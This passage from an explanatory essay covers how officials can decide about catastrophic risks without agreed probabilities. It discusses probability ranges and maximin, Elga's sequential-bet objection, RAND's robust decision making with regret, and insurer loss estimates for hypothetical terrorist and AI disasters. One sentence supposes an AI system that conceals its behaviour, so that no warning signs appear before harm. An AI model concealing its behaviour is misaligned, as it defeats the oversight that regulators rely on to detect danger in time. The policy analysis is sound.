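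The maximin rule avoids this dependence on the status quo, but its results change with the uncertainties that officials include. Suppose there is also up to a 20% chance that the strict policy would delay a medical advance worth $40 billion. That adds $8 billion to the strict policy's worst-case expected cost, for a total of $18.1 billion, so officials following the rule would now choose the light policy. Someone who prefers one policy could therefore try to change the result by adding another possible harm from the other.

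A single probability doesn't remove the burden of proof either. An official's choice of the mean of a panel's answers over the median may decide the rating, and readers are less likely to notice. With a range, she has to say openly what happens when the rating is undetermined. She could treat the risk as high or not high, or require something in between, such as more testing and a temporary safeguard. The last option suits risks for which better evidence is likely soon.

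Ranges can also lead to bad results when choices come one after another, as the philosopher Adam Elga has argued. An official who gives a catastrophe a 1–20% chance and follows the maximin rule would refuse to pay $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, because at a 1% chance the ticket is worth only $1. If she were then offered a ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe, she would refuse to pay $90 for it, because at a 20% chance of catastrophe it is worth only $80. Together the tickets cost $95 and pay $100 whatever happens, so she would have turned down a certain profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would have bought at least one of them.

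One reply is that she could have bought both if she had known the second offer was coming, so she should plan for a series of choices when she can. Hill also points out that people who use ranges correctly never accept bets that guarantee a loss. Missing a sure gain is a smaller failing, and he thinks the problems single probabilities have with severe uncertainty outweigh any advantage they have in a series of choices.

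Another difficulty with Hill's account is that people can divide a large decision into small ones. A regulator who considers ten AI model releases separately might treat each as minor and use a narrow range, even though she would use a wide one for all ten together. She can avoid this by setting the stakes for the whole programme of releases, but someone has to decide which releases the programme includes.

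### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts begin with a proposed policy and simulate it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely each combination is. They look for the conditions that make the policy fail, change the policy to deal with them and run the simulations again. They ask only at the end how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

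They often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available one under the same assumptions. In the example above, the light policy's largest regret is $6 billion, at a 20% chance of the loss. The strict policy's is $1.6 billion, at 1%. An analyst might design a third policy that starts with light measures and monitoring for $0.3 billion, and adds $2 billion of strict measures if warning signs appear. Suppose the signs appear when the chance is 20% but not when it is 1%, and the full policy removes only 55% of the risk, instead of 60%, because it starts late. Including expected losses, this third policy would cost $1.1 billion in the low-risk case and $11.3 billion in the high-risk case. Its largest regret would be $1.2 billion, less than that of either original policy.

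If the signs never appear in the high-risk case, its regret is $6.2 billion, the largest of the three. Officials then argue about whether there would be a warning in time, instead of about the probability of the catastrophe. Smaller incidents might provide a warning for cyberattacks, but they might not for an AI system that conceals its behaviour.

Robert Lempert and Myles Collins tested the approach in 2007 on a simulated lake that would suffer lasting damage if pollution passed an unknown level. They found it most useful when uncertainty is deep and there are many policies to choose from. It still requires some judgments of probability, because analysts have to decide which assumptions are plausible enough to simulate. If they included a zero chance of catastrophe, for example, even the light policy would sometimes be a waste of money.

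### Costing hypothetical disasters

Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks for that. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares the cost of very large attacks with insurers. Since 2017, the Treasury has had insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia. The explosion hits 11 data centres, and a simultaneous cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The form specifies the coordinates of the explosion, the damage at each distance from it, the share of workers killed and how quickly cloud services return, with full service after seven days. Each insurer uses these details to work out its losses on the policies it has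 sold, without having to estimate how likely the attack is.

In the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion in insured losses, of which the government would initially pay $4.8 billion. Nearly 90% of the total comes from cyber policies, so interruptions to businesses that depend on the cloud would cost far more than the explosion. An official can learn this without knowing the probability of the attack. The total excludes small insurers, uninsured losses and legal liability, so the full cost would be higher.

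Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar yearly exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that military-style war games already produce AI disaster scenarios but don't systematically estimate the losses, and that insurers have the staff and methods to do so. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the terrorism scenarios are narrow, while an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, but they argue that many of the harms, such as those from a cyberattack, would be familiar to insurers even if AI were a new cause.

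Indirect losses could still make the totals very uncertain. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, and the wider cost in the trillions if insurers withdraw cover and investors leave the industry. The estimate changes more than tenfold depending on which consequences the analysts count.

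Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. But the terrorism form gives underwriters no way to do that, since an insurer would report the same loss for the Ashburn attack whether its chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion. A large figure published without a probability could just as easily increase alarm.

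An earlier, more mathematical version of the proposal does include probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) would have one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Carpenter and colleagues see the main benefit as getting people to think of disasters nobody had imagined, which forecasts can't include until someone describes them. But the underwriters would have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than other experts do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers need to know how often losses occur and how large they are before they can set prices.

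Officials can sometimes make a decision with only a cost estimate and a range of probabilities. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and would halve the chance of an attack like the one in Ashburn. Counting only the $14.6 billion in insured losses, the measure is worth buying if the chance of the attack during its lifetime is above about 1.4%. A range of 2–20% is enough to justify buying it, since the whole range is above that threshold. A range of 0.1–20% doesn't settle the decision because part of it is below the threshold.
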